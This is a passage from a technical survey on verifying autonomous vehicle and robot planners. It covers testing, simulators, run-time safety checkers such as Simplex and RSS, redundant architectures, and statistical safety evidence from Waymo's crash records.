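The standard version handled 74.1% of the scripts without an error or a hang. An early version built with a formal design method handled 72.7%, and a later one 95.9%. The early version lacked a family of protections because its developers had accidentally left a connection out of the model, and the tests revealed the omission.

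The best version received 12 bad verdicts, but the group concluded that 11 were false alarms. In those runs, the log had recorded two almost simultaneous events in the wrong order, so a correct reaction looked like a mistake. Excluding the false alarms, the version handled 292 of the 293 scripts correctly. Powell and colleagues point out that the opposite error is harder to find, because nobody has a reason to examine a dangerous reaction that looks correct in the log.

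The group also had no authoritative specification. In the standard version, the checker flagged behaviour that turned out to be an undocumented feature. The group had to improve the oracle and the software together, investigating each odd result to find out which was at fault.

### Coverage, simulators and the value of a pass

Coverage is the share of the software, or of the possible situations, that tests exercise. Kim and colleagues' tests ran 83.63% of the functions and 63.22% of the decision outcomes in the parts of Apollo's planner they measured. One stage, in which the car creeps into a junction before turning right, never ran because the car always moved off too fast to trigger it. The group tested only 30 of the 80 possible transitions between Apollo's driving modes, partly because the simulator's maps lacked details such as yield signs and parking spaces.

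Tests with high code coverage can still miss a fault. Testing Apollo with an empty lane and then with one that is actually blocked would cover both outcomes of its width comparison, but neither test would show that the buffers make Apollo stop for boxes outside the lane. Tests can also cover situations unevenly. Carla's ten built-in maps contain only two roundabouts, so randomly chosen routes seldom include one.

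Testers also usually assume that a planner that passes a hard test would pass an easier version of it, and that one that completes a manoeuvre would also complete it from any point along the way. If a car gives way to a fast vehicle but pulls out in front of a slower one at the same distance, passing the harder test is no evidence that it would pass the easier one. Li and colleagues call the two assumed properties rationality and determinacy, and report that most of the eight open driving systems they tested lacked them. Showing that a planner's heuristics behave predictably was already on Fox and colleagues' list of open challenges in 2005.

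A test can also give the wrong result because of the simulator it runs in. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) runs the same test in three simulators and counts a failure as valid only if it occurs in all three. This removes failures caused by flaws specific to one simulator, but it may also discard a real fault that only the most detailed simulator can reproduce. The three may also share an unrealistic simplification, such as tyres that never slip, and so agree on a wrong result.

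To measure how well simulated results transfer to the road, engineers need to repeat the same scenarios with a real car on a test track, then count how many simulated failures recur and how many simulated passes turn into failures. Agreement between simulators doesn't measure this. The figures for Apollo and Autoware come from simulation, and Cheng and colleagues also gave the planner perfect information about its surroundings. *nuPlan-R* found that even changing the simulated traffic can affect the results. Powell and colleagues ran their tests in simulation to avoid damaging the rover, but warned that some problems with timing, sensors and motors may appear only on the real machine.

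Passing a test suite therefore shows only that this version of the planner broke none of the testers' rules in these scenarios and this simulator. Li and colleagues conclude that current tests cannot guarantee a driving system's essential properties strongly enough. They recommend that developers design planners to behave consistently so that results from one test apply to others.

A test suite gives more conclusive results for faults that testers already know about, because they can rerun the same test on each new version. Wan and colleagues found the fault with the cardboard boxes in Apollo 5.0 and confirmed it was still there in version 6.0.

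## Catching bad decisions while the system runs

Engineers also add software that checks a planner's decisions as it makes them, because rerunning old tests doesn't help with faults that nobody has found yet.

Like a plan validator's task, such a checker's task is easier than the planner's, because it judges only one proposed path at a time. Engineers can therefore keep the checker small enough to read in full, test thoroughly and perhaps prove correct. If the checker works, a faulty planner may make the car slow or late, but the checker blocks its dangerous commands. To show that the car is safe, engineers then have to verify the checker and whatever takes over after a rejection, but not the planner.

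### Safety bags

The simplest run-time checks test one value at a time. A watchdog timer raises an alarm when a program takes too long to respond. A reasonableness check tests whether a number is plausible, such as whether a requested speed is within the motors' range. Crestani, Godary-Dejean and Lapierre (2015), in *Enhancing Fault Tolerance of Autonomous Mobile Robots*, describe a safety bag as a reasonableness check for more complex properties. Their example is R2C, a component of the LAAS robots. R2C is part of the laboratory's work on controlling a robot's actions in real time, which Py and Ingrand presented in *Dependable execution control for autonomous robots* (2004).

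A safety bag could have stopped the hospital robot whose domain model lacked a precondition. The planner commands the robot to pick up the tray and then drive. The bag keeps its own record that the arm is extended and has a rule against driving in that position, so it rejects the command to drive. Unlike a plan validator, which relies on the planner's model, the bag catches the mistake because someone wrote its rule separately from that model.

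After the rejection, the planner makes a new plan from the same faulty model, so the new plan also leaves out folding the arm. The robot stays safely in the kitchen with the tray, but the patients don't get their lunch. Crestani and colleagues note that robots that cannot recover by themselves usually end the mission in a safe state.

They also criticise developers' usual practice of scattering such checks through the code with no overall view. If a robot has forty checks in a dozen programs, an engineer can't easily tell whether any covers the arm. Putting the rules in one component makes them easier to review and test.

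### The Simplex switch

A stationary robot can refuse a command, but a moving car or aircraft needs something to do instead. The Simplex architecture pairs a complex controller with a simple one that engineers have verified, and adds a switch that gives control to the simple one while it can still keep the system safe. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described the principle in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) summarises Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

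Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* illustrates the principle with a program that sorts a list. Bubble sort is slow but simple enough to verify. A faster program may be too complex for that. Sha's design lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any, then checks that each item is in the right order relative to the next. For a million items, this check takes 999,999 comparisons, whereas bubble sort may need about 500 billion. If the fast program gets the order wrong or exceeds a time limit, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The final list is therefore always correct, even if a person sorting by hand replaces the fast program.

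A checker can verify that a list is sorted correctly, but it often can't determine whether a steering command is right. Simplex instead checks the state the command would leave the machine in, and accepts the command if the simple controller could still recover from that state.

For example, a car approaching a stationary lorry at a steady 15 m/s needs 22.5 metres to stop if its simple controller brakes at 5 m/s². If the switch checks ten times a second, the car covers 1.5 metres between checks, so the simple controller has to take over by the time the lorry is 24 metres away. Before that point, the planner's reasons for holding the car's speed don't matter, because the car can still stop.

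The Boeing 777 uses the same principle. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated and was new with the aircraft. Its secondary controller uses control laws that Boeing developed for the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years when Sha wrote. The normal controller should keep the 777 within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

Sha sets three conditions for such a design. Faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the simple controller or the switch. The simple controller must always run on time, and it must work correctly despite every fault the engineers have planned for. *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016) also requires a switch that is verified to keep the system from ever entering an unsafe state.

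Even the simple controller can be hard to prove correct in advance, for example if it is a neural network. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) shows that checks at run time can replace this proof. This is similar to validating each of a planner's plans instead of verifying the planner.

### A following distance for cars

In a car, the complex controller is the planner, and the simple one is a fallback manoeuvre such as braking in lane. The switch needs a test of whether the fallback would still work. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of such tests called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The three worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. They started from the legal duty to take reasonable care. Because no car can guarantee that it will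 never be in an accident, they aimed for a car that never causes one.

Each RSS rule consists of a condition and a proper response. The condition uses only present quantities, such as speeds and distances, so a program can check it immediately. The proper response is a fixed way of driving, such as braking at a stated rate, that avoids a collision if it starts while the condition is true. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains that a program can therefore judge future safety by checking only the present situation. This requires assumptions about how other vehicles behave.

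*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) fits these rules into Simplex. The planner drives while the condition holds, and the proper response takes over when the condition fails. The planner regains control once the condition holds again with some margin. Without the margin, control could switch back and forth several times a second.

The rule for following another car requires at least this distance:

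d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

Here v is the following car's speed and u is the lead car's. The response time is ρ, and a is the following car's maximum acceleration during that time. The following car can brake at b or more, and the lead car at B at most. The first two terms give the distance the following car covers before it starts to brake. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the lead car's. If the result is negative, the rule sets the distance to zero.

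Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds and a possible acceleration of 2 m/s². The following car can brake at 4 m/s² and the lead car at 8 m/s². The distance is then

10 + 0.25 + 21²/8 − 20²/16 = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40 metres

If the following car can brake at 6 m/s², its braking distance falls to 36.75 metres and the required gap falls to 22 metres. The required gap also depends on other assumptions.

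| Assumptions | Required distance |
|---|---|
| As above, own braking 4 m/s² | 40 m |
| Own braking 6 m/s² | 22 m |
| Own braking 4 m/s², response time 1 second | 57 m |
| Own braking 4 m/s², lead braking 10 m/s² | 45 m |
| Own braking 1.5 m/s² on ice, lead car on dry road | 132 m |

The proof is valid in every row, but it protects the car only if the assumed numbers are correct. If engineers assume the car can brake at 6 m/s², but worn tyres reduce the real figure to 4, the checker approves a gap of 22 metres when the car needs 40. If the lead car then brakes as hard as it can, the car behind hits it at about 12 m/s (44 km/h), despite having obeyed the rule throughout.

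### Choosing the numbers

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines how hard it is to know these numbers. Weast worked at Intel, which was then testing RSS with Mobileye. Overheated or wet brakes, cold tyres and worn tread can weaken a car's braking. The lead car may brake harder than expected because its owner has fitted better tyres. Most cars aren't designed to brake at more than about 9.8 m/s², but nobody can guarantee that every car on a public road stays below that.

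The road also affects how hard a car can brake. On a descent at angle θ, a car can brake at no more than g(μ cos θ − sin θ), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ measures the grip between tyre and road. With a μ of 0.4, the limit is 3.9 m/s² on the flat and 2.9 m/s² on a 10% descent. If the lead car can still brake at 8 m/s², the required gap in the example grows from 41 to 61 metres. A bend reduces braking further, because turning the car uses some of the tyres' grip.

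Koopman and colleagues also found that the formula can give too small a gap, because it compares only where the two cars stop and doesn't check whether they collide before then. If the following car brakes at 8 m/s² and the lead car at only 4, with the other values unchanged, the formula gives a negative number and the rule allows a gap of zero. But the lead car slows down first, and the following car gains 0.75 metres on it during the response time and another 1.1 metres before their speeds match. The cars therefore need a gap of about 1.9 metres. The group added a term to the formula for such cases.

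When the numbers are uncertain, assuming the worst makes the car hard to use. If cars are 5 metres long and travel at 20 m/s, a lane can carry about 2,700 cars an hour with gaps of 22 metres, 1,600 with gaps of 40 metres, and 525 with the gap needed for ice. Other drivers would also keep moving into the longer gaps. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore wanted manufacturers to settle the values with regulators.

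Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational design domain into small segments, such as dry flat roads and icy hills, with separate limits for each. The proof can then be exact within a segment. The uncertainty is then about whether the car has identified its segment correctly, which is again a belief in the knowledge base.

RSS also depends on other drivers acting to avoid a collision. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal study of the rules, explains that two cars approaching each other in the same lane share this responsibility. If a car pulls out round the delivery van at 10 m/s towards another car travelling at the same speed, and both can brake at 4 m/s², each needs about 20 metres to stop. The rule therefore requires about 41 metres between them, which is enough only if the other driver brakes too.

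### Ways a checker can fail

A checker that gets its facts from the planner's perception software also gets that software's mistakes. In the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, even a perfect checker would have approved the planner's path if it had used the same wrong predictions. Volvo's separate braking system did much better in simulation, though the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

A planner and a checker that use different sensors can still make the same mistake. Suppose the planner's cameras miss one pedestrian in 10,000, and so does the checker's radar. If the misses are independent, both systems miss the same pedestrian once in 100 million times. If just 1% of the misses have a cause that affects both, such as heavy spray, both systems miss the same pedestrian about once in a million times, or 100 times as often. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want at least two independent subsystems to detect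 every object. They treat perception as a separate problem from the driving rules, so proving the rules doesn't show that perception is reliable.

Sometimes no safe action exists. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car surrounded by others, which cannot stop one of them from steering into it. Koopman and colleagues add that a change in the road can create danger even when every driver follows the rules, as when a car keeping a proper distance for dry asphalt reaches a patch of ice. In such cases a checker can select the least harmful response, but the proof no longer applies.

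An unnecessary emergency stop can also cause a crash. Suppose a planner proposes one dangerous trajectory every 1,000 hours, half of such trajectories would end in a crash, and the checker catches 90% of them. The checker then prevents 0.45 crashes per 1,000 hours. At ten checks a second, it makes 36 million checks in that time. If it wrongly rejects one safe trajectory in 10 million, the car makes 3.6 needless stops, which add 0.036 crashes if one stop in 100 leads to a crash. If it wrongly rejects one in 100,000, the car makes 360 needless stops, which add 3.6 crashes, and the car would be safer without the checker. Uber introduced its one-second braking delay in response to the risk from needless stops.

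The checker's rules can also be incomplete. A checker that enforced only following distances would have let Waymo's cars drive past stopped school buses, because nothing was in their way. Engineers can add rules for buses, police officers and smoke, but each rule makes the checker larger and harder to verify. A checker that covered every danger on the street would be about as complex as the planner, so engineers would no longer have a reason to trust it more. They therefore have to choose a few dangers that matter most and can be stated simply. Waymo's AI-based monitor may recognise more kinds of danger, but nobody can read it in full, so confidence in it has to come from tests and from its independence from the main software.

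### Two planners with different models

A fallback such as braking keeps a machine safe by interrupting its task. LAAS tried to let a robot finish the task by giving it a second planner. Powell, Arlat and colleagues, in *Tolerance of Design Faults*, describe a coordinator called FTplan, which manages planners whose domain models different design choices have made as unlike as possible. Voting between them wouldn't work, since two correct planners may produce completely different plans. FTplan's design looks for errors in four other ways:

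- A watchdog timer detects a search that is too slow or has become stuck.
- A plan analyser checks a finished plan against a set of constraints before the robot carries it out.
- A plan failure detector reports when an action in the plan fails.
- A goal checker tests whether the robot is actually achieving its goals.

When one of these detects an error, FTplan requests a plan from the other planner that starts from the robot's current situation and covers the remaining goals. It can later return to the planner that failed, because a correct plan may have met an unexpected obstacle, and a planner with a faulty model may still work well where the fault has no effect. If every planner fails from the same situation, FTplan reports that the mission has failed so that the robot can enter a safe state. FTplan has no backup, so it has to be simple enough for engineers to show, or at least reasonably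 assume, that it has no faults.

The group tested a prototype on a simulated planetary rover that had to photograph rocks, communicate with an orbiter at set times and return to its starting point. The tests used two models. The first described positions by coordinates and had already worked several times on a real robot. The second was new and described positions by name, such as the location of a particular rock, so the planner had to handle movement differently.

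The researchers then put 28 mutations, small deliberate errors that imitate a designer's mistakes, into the first model one at a time. For each mutation, they compared a rover that had only the faulty model with a rover that had both models. They tested each rover on four increasingly demanding missions in each of four worlds with increasingly difficult obstacles. Because small differences in timing could change the outcome, they ran each of the 16 combinations three times, making 48 runs per rover for each mutation. At about 20 minutes a run, testing one rover with all 28 mutations took around 450 hours, too long for the group to add more repetitions.

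Compared with the faulty model alone, adding the second planner reduced the number of failed missions by 41% in the three easier worlds and by 29% across all four. A mission counted as failed if the rover missed even one goal. The fourth world had many long, thin obstacles, and missions there often failed even with a fault-free planner, so a second planner could prevent fewer failures. *Fault tolerant planning*, the later article on this work, reports no significant loss of performance from the added mechanisms.

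The rover with two planners still did worse than a rover with a single fault-free model. The prototype had no plan analyser, because designing one was a separate research problem. It therefore detected a bad plan only after something had gone wrong during the mission, when a goal might already be out of reach. For example, if a faulty plan sent the rover to a distant rock at the wrong time, the rover could miss its chance to communicate with the orbiter, which no new plan could recover. An analyser could catch some of these errors earlier, but only if its constraints were correct where the faulty model was wrong.

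The researchers also never tested two models with the same mistake, because they put mutations only in the first model. Two engineers who write separate models for the hospital robot may both forget that its arm sticks out.

### Programs that fail together

Software engineers have studied this problem since the 1970s, mainly through N-version programming, in which several teams write programs to the same specification and the system votes on their outputs. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the best-known experiment. They ran 27 programs that students had written separately on one million test inputs, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if they failed independently.

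Even programs written independently can fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose three programs each fail on one input in 1,000. If the failures are independent, at least two programs fail on about one input in 333,000, so a majority vote is about 330 times as reliable as a single program. Now suppose that 1% of inputs are difficult, and that each program fails on a random tenth of those and on no others. Each program still fails on one input in 1,000, but at least two now fail on about one input in 3,600, so the vote is less than four times as reliable as a single program.

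Researchers have interpreted the evidence both optimistically and pessimistically. Powell and colleagues call the early experiment controversial but consider its results consistent with other work, in which the benefit depends on how independently the versions fail and how well the voting works. A later study processed the same results differently and found voting substantially more reliable than a single program. The example above can support either interpretation, since it shows a fourfold improvement but also a missing factor of 90.

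Writing two different programs also costs more than writing one. Powell and colleagues cite a study of a working system that put the extra cost, from functional specification to system tests, at between 42% and 71%. Airbus accepted such costs for the flight controls of the A320. Each computer has a control lane and a monitor lane, which run different programs on the same inputs. Only the control lane moves the aircraft's control surfaces, and if the lanes disagree, the computer disconnects its output and another takes over. The four computers that control pitch are of two types, with different processors and manufacturers, so four different programs, two for each type, do the same job.

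Comparing the two computing lanes works because both calculate the same quantity, such as the angle of an aircraft's elevator. Two car planners that both work correctly may choose different manoeuvres, so comparing them could shut down a car that has no fault. A car with several planners needs a vote that tolerates such differences, or a separate checker for each planner's output.

### Redundant architectures for cars

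*Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) compares four designs for a car that drives itself on motorways without supervision. It extends a 2025 conference paper that covered fewer designs.

Triple modular redundancy uses three complete driving systems with different software, and voters accept outputs that are similar enough. The channel-wise design has one main system, one fallback system and a monitor that checks both. The layer-wise design gives the main and fallback systems a checker each. In AD-EYE, a supervisor sets limits for the main system, and a fallback system takes over if the main one exceeds them, but nothing checks the fallback's output. If any of these designs has no trustworthy command left, the car performs a stop it has stored in advance.

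The group modelled each design as a set of parts that fail at random. A complex part, such as a planner or monitor, failed once in 100,000 hours on average, and a simple voter or selector once in a million hours. In the main comparison, 12.5% of failures in complex parts came from causes that could affect several at once. A failed part gave dangerous output 30% of the time and otherwise went silent. The stored stop succeeded 85% of the time. The group calculated how likely each design was to reach an unsafe state or stop working altogether over periods of up to 35,000 hours.

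| Design | Avoiding unsafe states | Keeping the car in operation |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise | Best | Behind only the voting designs with less disagreement |
| Channel-wise | Second by the end of the period | Second worst |
| Triple redundancy, systems rarely disagree | Third by the end of the period | Among the best |
| AD-EYE | Fourth | In the middle |
| Triple redundancy, systems often disagree | Worst | Worst |

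With triple redundancy, three systems vote on what the car should do. If correct systems rarely disagree, the car can keep driving after one fails. But if they disagree about once in 10,000 hours, the car repeatedly has to use its stored stopping maneuver, which fails 15% of the time.

The designs rank differently over the very long run. The model doesn't include repairs, so every car eventually ends in a safe stop or an unsafe state. AD-EYE had the largest share of safe stops, followed by the channel-wise design, while the layer-wise design did only about as well as triple redundancy with rare disagreement. Designs that keep the car driving after a first failure leave it with less protection against the next one. For a company that finds and repairs failures quickly, the early results matter more.

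In these models, a monitor also adds risk. In the channel-wise design, a monitor that goes silent can make the car use its stored stop even though the main system is working. At the assumed rates, a monitor fails silently on its own about six times in a million hours, and 15% of the resulting stops go wrong, so this alone leads to an unsafe state about once in a million hours. Changing the success rate of the stored stop had a much larger effect on the channel-wise design and AD-EYE than on the other designs.

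When Drago and colleagues varied the share of failures with a common cause from 5% to 20%, the proportions of safe and unsafe outcomes hardly changed. This is only weak evidence that shared faults are harmless, because their model treats them as random events that occur at a low, constant rate. If every planner's model lacks the same rule, the fault is present from the first day and takes effect whenever a situation calls for that rule. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues similarly distinguish functional safety, which concerns broken hardware and software bugs, from nominal safety, which concerns whether a system that works as designed makes safe decisions.

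Drago and colleagues gave equivalent parts the same failure rates in all four designs because no established data supported different ones. The rates were preliminary estimates, in line with guidelines the team had agreed on with an industry working group.

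## What miles driven without a crash can prove

Drago and colleagues had to assume failure rates for planners and monitors. The direct way to measure these rates is to operate the machines and count the failures, which is easy if they fail often.

*Fault Tolerance in Control Architectures for Mobile Robots* (Crestani and Godary-Dejean, 2012) summarises J. Carlson's survey of 24 early ground robots, used for jobs such as searching the ruins of the World Trade Center and clearing mines in Bosnia. On average, they failed every 6 to 20 hours. Robots from two makers, Inuktun and iRobot, both ran for about six hours between failures, but Inuktun's were available 90% of the time and iRobot's only 36%, because iRobot's failures were harder to repair. Army robots failed about once a day, and 95% of those failures ended the mission. Mechanical failures were the most common, but control systems also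 failed frequently and left the robot unresponsive until somebody rebooted it. Since the robots communicated with distant operators, the survey mostly measures the reliability of the machinery rather than how well the robots made decisions.

More recent figures for driverless cars are far better, though they count different events. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2020) analysed 51 months of Waymo's tests with a human driver on board. By the end, its best estimate was a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles before the driver next took over, or about 300 hours at 25 mph. According to Waymo, its cars without a driver were having one injury crash per 1.5 million miles by June 2026. At the same speed, that is about 60,000 hours of driving per injury crash.

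The rarer the failures, the longer it takes to measure their rate. Chance alone makes a count of x failures vary by about √x, so the 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√x of the count. Measuring the rate to within 20% therefore takes (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 failures. A robot that fails every 6.1 hours will reach that number in under a month of continuous work. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so autonomous cars with the same death rate would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles to reach 96 deaths.

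### The zero-failure bound

A company would rather not wait for 96 deaths, or for one. It can instead ask how much a record with no deaths would prove. If a car has a fatal failure with probability R in each mile, and each mile is independent of the others, the chance of driving n miles without one is

(1 − R)ⁿ ≈ e^(−Rn)

To be 95% confident that the true rate is below R, the company has to drive far enough that a car with rate R would have had only a 5% chance of a clean record. For confidence C, that means setting e^(−Rn) equal to 1 − C, which gives

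n = −ln(1 − C)/R

With C at 0.95, the top of the fraction is about 3, and dividing it by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives 275 million miles without a death. This is the best-known number in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. At 50% confidence, which carmakers sometimes accept for components, 64 million miles would be enough. A single death during the test would raise the 95% requirement to about 435 million miles.

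| What the company wants to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, after a clean record | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The cars do 20% better than people | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row assumes 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. If the cars' death rate were only 5% lower, showing it would take 215 billion miles. A large improvement takes far fewer miles to detect than a small one, which matters for the fleet results below.

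Derek Jones, a software engineer, called Kalra and Paddock's assumption of 100 cars silly, since 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking what a company can show before it releases its cars to the public, and a company with 100,000 driverless cars on the road has already released them.

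The 95% means that a car at or above the stated rate would have produced such a clean record at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the car is safe. Calculating that probability also requires an estimate of how safe the car was likely to be before it drove at all.

### What a clean record predicts

Bayesian inference starts from such a view, called a prior, and updates it with evidence. The simplest prior is flat, so that every failure rate λ is equally likely at the start. After t miles without a failure, high rates have become less plausible, and the probability density of λ is te^(−λt). A car with rate λ has a chance of e^(−λs) of driving s more miles without a failure. Averaging that over all possible rates gives

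∫ te^(−λt) e^(−λs) dλ = t/(t + s)

By this formula, the chance of repeating any clean record is one half, and the chance of then going ten times as far without a failure is one in eleven. Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles from 2009 to 2015 with no deaths. Average American drivers cover about 92 million miles per death. The formula gives the cars a 1.4% chance of driving another 92 million miles without one. The chance is so low because 1.3 million miles is too short a record to show much about such a rare event, not because the cars were found to be dangerous.

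Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made the argument in 1993 about aircraft, whose designers claimed rates of one accident per billion hours. The zero-failure bound would require 3 billion hours of flying to support that claim, which would take one aircraft about 340,000 years. If a new type flies 5,000 hours before certification, the flat prior gives it a chance of about one in 200,000 of flying another billion hours without an accident. In Strigini's summary, they concluded that the flying done before certification added almost nothing to people's existing confidence, and that the other evidence people relied on didn't justify the claim either. In the same year, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded that nobody could measure software reliability at this level by testing. They thought running several versions of a program together didn't solve the problem, because showing that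 the versions fail independently would take just as much testing.

### Adding what engineers already know

A flat prior leaves out everything a company did before its cars reached the road. The company may have proved parts of the software correct, tested a safety checker thoroughly and run millions of simulations. But to turn that work into a complete prior, engineers must assign a probability to every possible failure rate, and few could defend the details. When there are no failures to count, the result can depend on those details.

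Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, which requires much less. The engineers state one belief, such as "we are 90% sure that this car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver". Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence after the test. If there have been no failures, the car under that prior is either exactly 100 times safer than a human driver or barely worse than one. An unsafe car that is barely worse than a human driver is the hardest kind to detect.

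In their example, the engineers' belief implies that out of 1,000 imaginary car designs, 900 have a rate of 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles and 100 have a rate of just over 1.09 per 100 million. If each design drives 69 million miles, about 893 of the 900 good designs and about 47 of the 100 bad ones would have no deaths. Nearly half of the bad designs would have none because 69 million miles is less than their average distance between deaths. So of the 940 designs with a clean record, 893, or 95%, are good.

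That is a quarter of the distance that Kalra and Paddock's formula requires. The saving comes entirely from the starting belief. For a starting confidence θ, a target confidence c, a goal ε and a human rate p, the distance is

n ≈ ln[c(1 − θ)/((1 − c)θ)]/(p − ε)

| Confidence before the test that the goal is met | Miles without a death to reach 95% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
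| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

The last row also shows the method's weakness, because engineers who are sure enough at the start don't need to drive at all. The case for safety then depends on whether their initial confidence was justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the best basis for a strong prior is a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by ordinary methods, but they call the general problem of justifying such priors unsolved. For instance, a checker that shares its perception with the planner would not justify a prior of 90%.

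The method requires much more driving after a death. A car 100 times safer than a human driver would rarely kill anyone in its first few hundred million miles, so a single death is strong evidence that the car isn't that safe. In Zhao and colleagues' analysis, someone who started out 90% confident that the car was that safe would need 3.9 billion miles with only one death to show a rate below 4.12 deaths per billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a flat prior. The result also depends on the lowest death rate any car could achieve, which nobody can measure. They set it at one death per million billion miles. At one per thousand billion, the requirement would fall to about 2.2 billion miles.

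### Crash rates of a real fleet

In 2016 these calculations were mostly hypothetical. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's headline figure. This doesn't settle their question, because Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries in its published comparison, and average human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over that distance, too few for a reliable comparison. The fleet has driven far enough to allow a meaningful comparison for less severe crashes.

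| Crashes in which | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone was seriously injured or killed | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| An airbag went off in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Anyone was injured | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences, and the intervals from the counts. The intervals allow for chance in Waymo's crashes but treat the human rate as exact. Waymo includes crashes that other drivers caused. Injury crashes fell most at junctions, where Waymo had 15 and human drivers would have had about 404, a 96% reduction. Rear-end collisions fell by only about half and make up nearly half of the remaining injury crashes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, an earlier peer-reviewed study by Kusano and colleagues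 at Waymo, found the same reduction at junctions after 56.7 million miles, with an interval of 87% to 99%.

Waymo did this analysis itself, although it publishes the underlying data and uses methods from peer-reviewed papers. The main outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. The preprint *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) starts from the crash reports that driverless-car companies had to file with the federal government from July 2021 to December 2024. These companies had to report almost any contact, while human drivers often don't report a scrape. The three researchers therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Two of the three had to agree, and they discussed the cases where no two did.

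Of 736 incidents, 22% passed. These included 64 crashes involving driverless Waymo cars over about 50 million miles, according to Carrier Management (2026). Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, as Smart Cities Dive reported. Waymo's rate is 68% lower, with a range of roughly 60% to 76% from chance variation in the 64 crashes. This range doesn't include some uncertainty from the researchers' judgment. Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often.

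The two analyses are not fully independent, because IIHS also had to use Waymo's own mileage figures. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because none of them publishes enough mileage data. But it found an 81% reduction in injury crashes (Axios, *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*, 2026), close to Waymo's 82%, even though the two groups counted crashes differently.

### Which human drivers

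Much of the argument about these results concerns the human crash rates used for comparison. Waymo calculates them from police records and traffic estimates in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It then raises the human injury rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes nationwide are never reported to the police, though the true figure may differ from city to city. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the rates for serious injuries or crashes that deploy airbags, so the correction can't explain those results.

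Confusing crashes with crashed vehicles would matter more. The United States has 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because an average crash involves 1.8 vehicles. Each Waymo car in a crash counts as one vehicle, so Waymo compares its rate with the crashed-vehicle rate. A critic who used the crash rate instead would make Waymo's cars look almost twice as bad.

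Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports a more basic criticism, that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so a new car full of expensive sensors ought to beat it. Critics think the result mainly shows that automatic emergency braking works. Waymo replies that it is measuring the effect of replacing the driving people actually do, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It has also worked with the insurer Swiss Re to compare its cars with the latest human-driven models, using insurance claims.

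The ordinary mix of drivers is a sensible comparison for a city deciding whether to allow the service, but it sets the bar too low for judging how good the planner is. If careful drivers in new cars crashed half as often as the average, Waymo's 82% reduction would shrink to 64%, which is still large. Emergency braking probably doesn't explain the whole reduction, since the biggest improvement was at junctions, where many dangers come from the side.

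Some conditions remain hard to match. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the traffic estimates are annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust for time of day. The comparison is therefore biased against its cars if they do more than their share of night driving, and in their favor if they do less. The benchmark also changes over time. Kalra and Paddock note that the US death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because vehicles improved.

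IIHS also has reservations. Its president, David Harkey, said in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) that the cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". Teoh and colleagues add that reading every report by hand will become impossible as fleets grow.

### After an update

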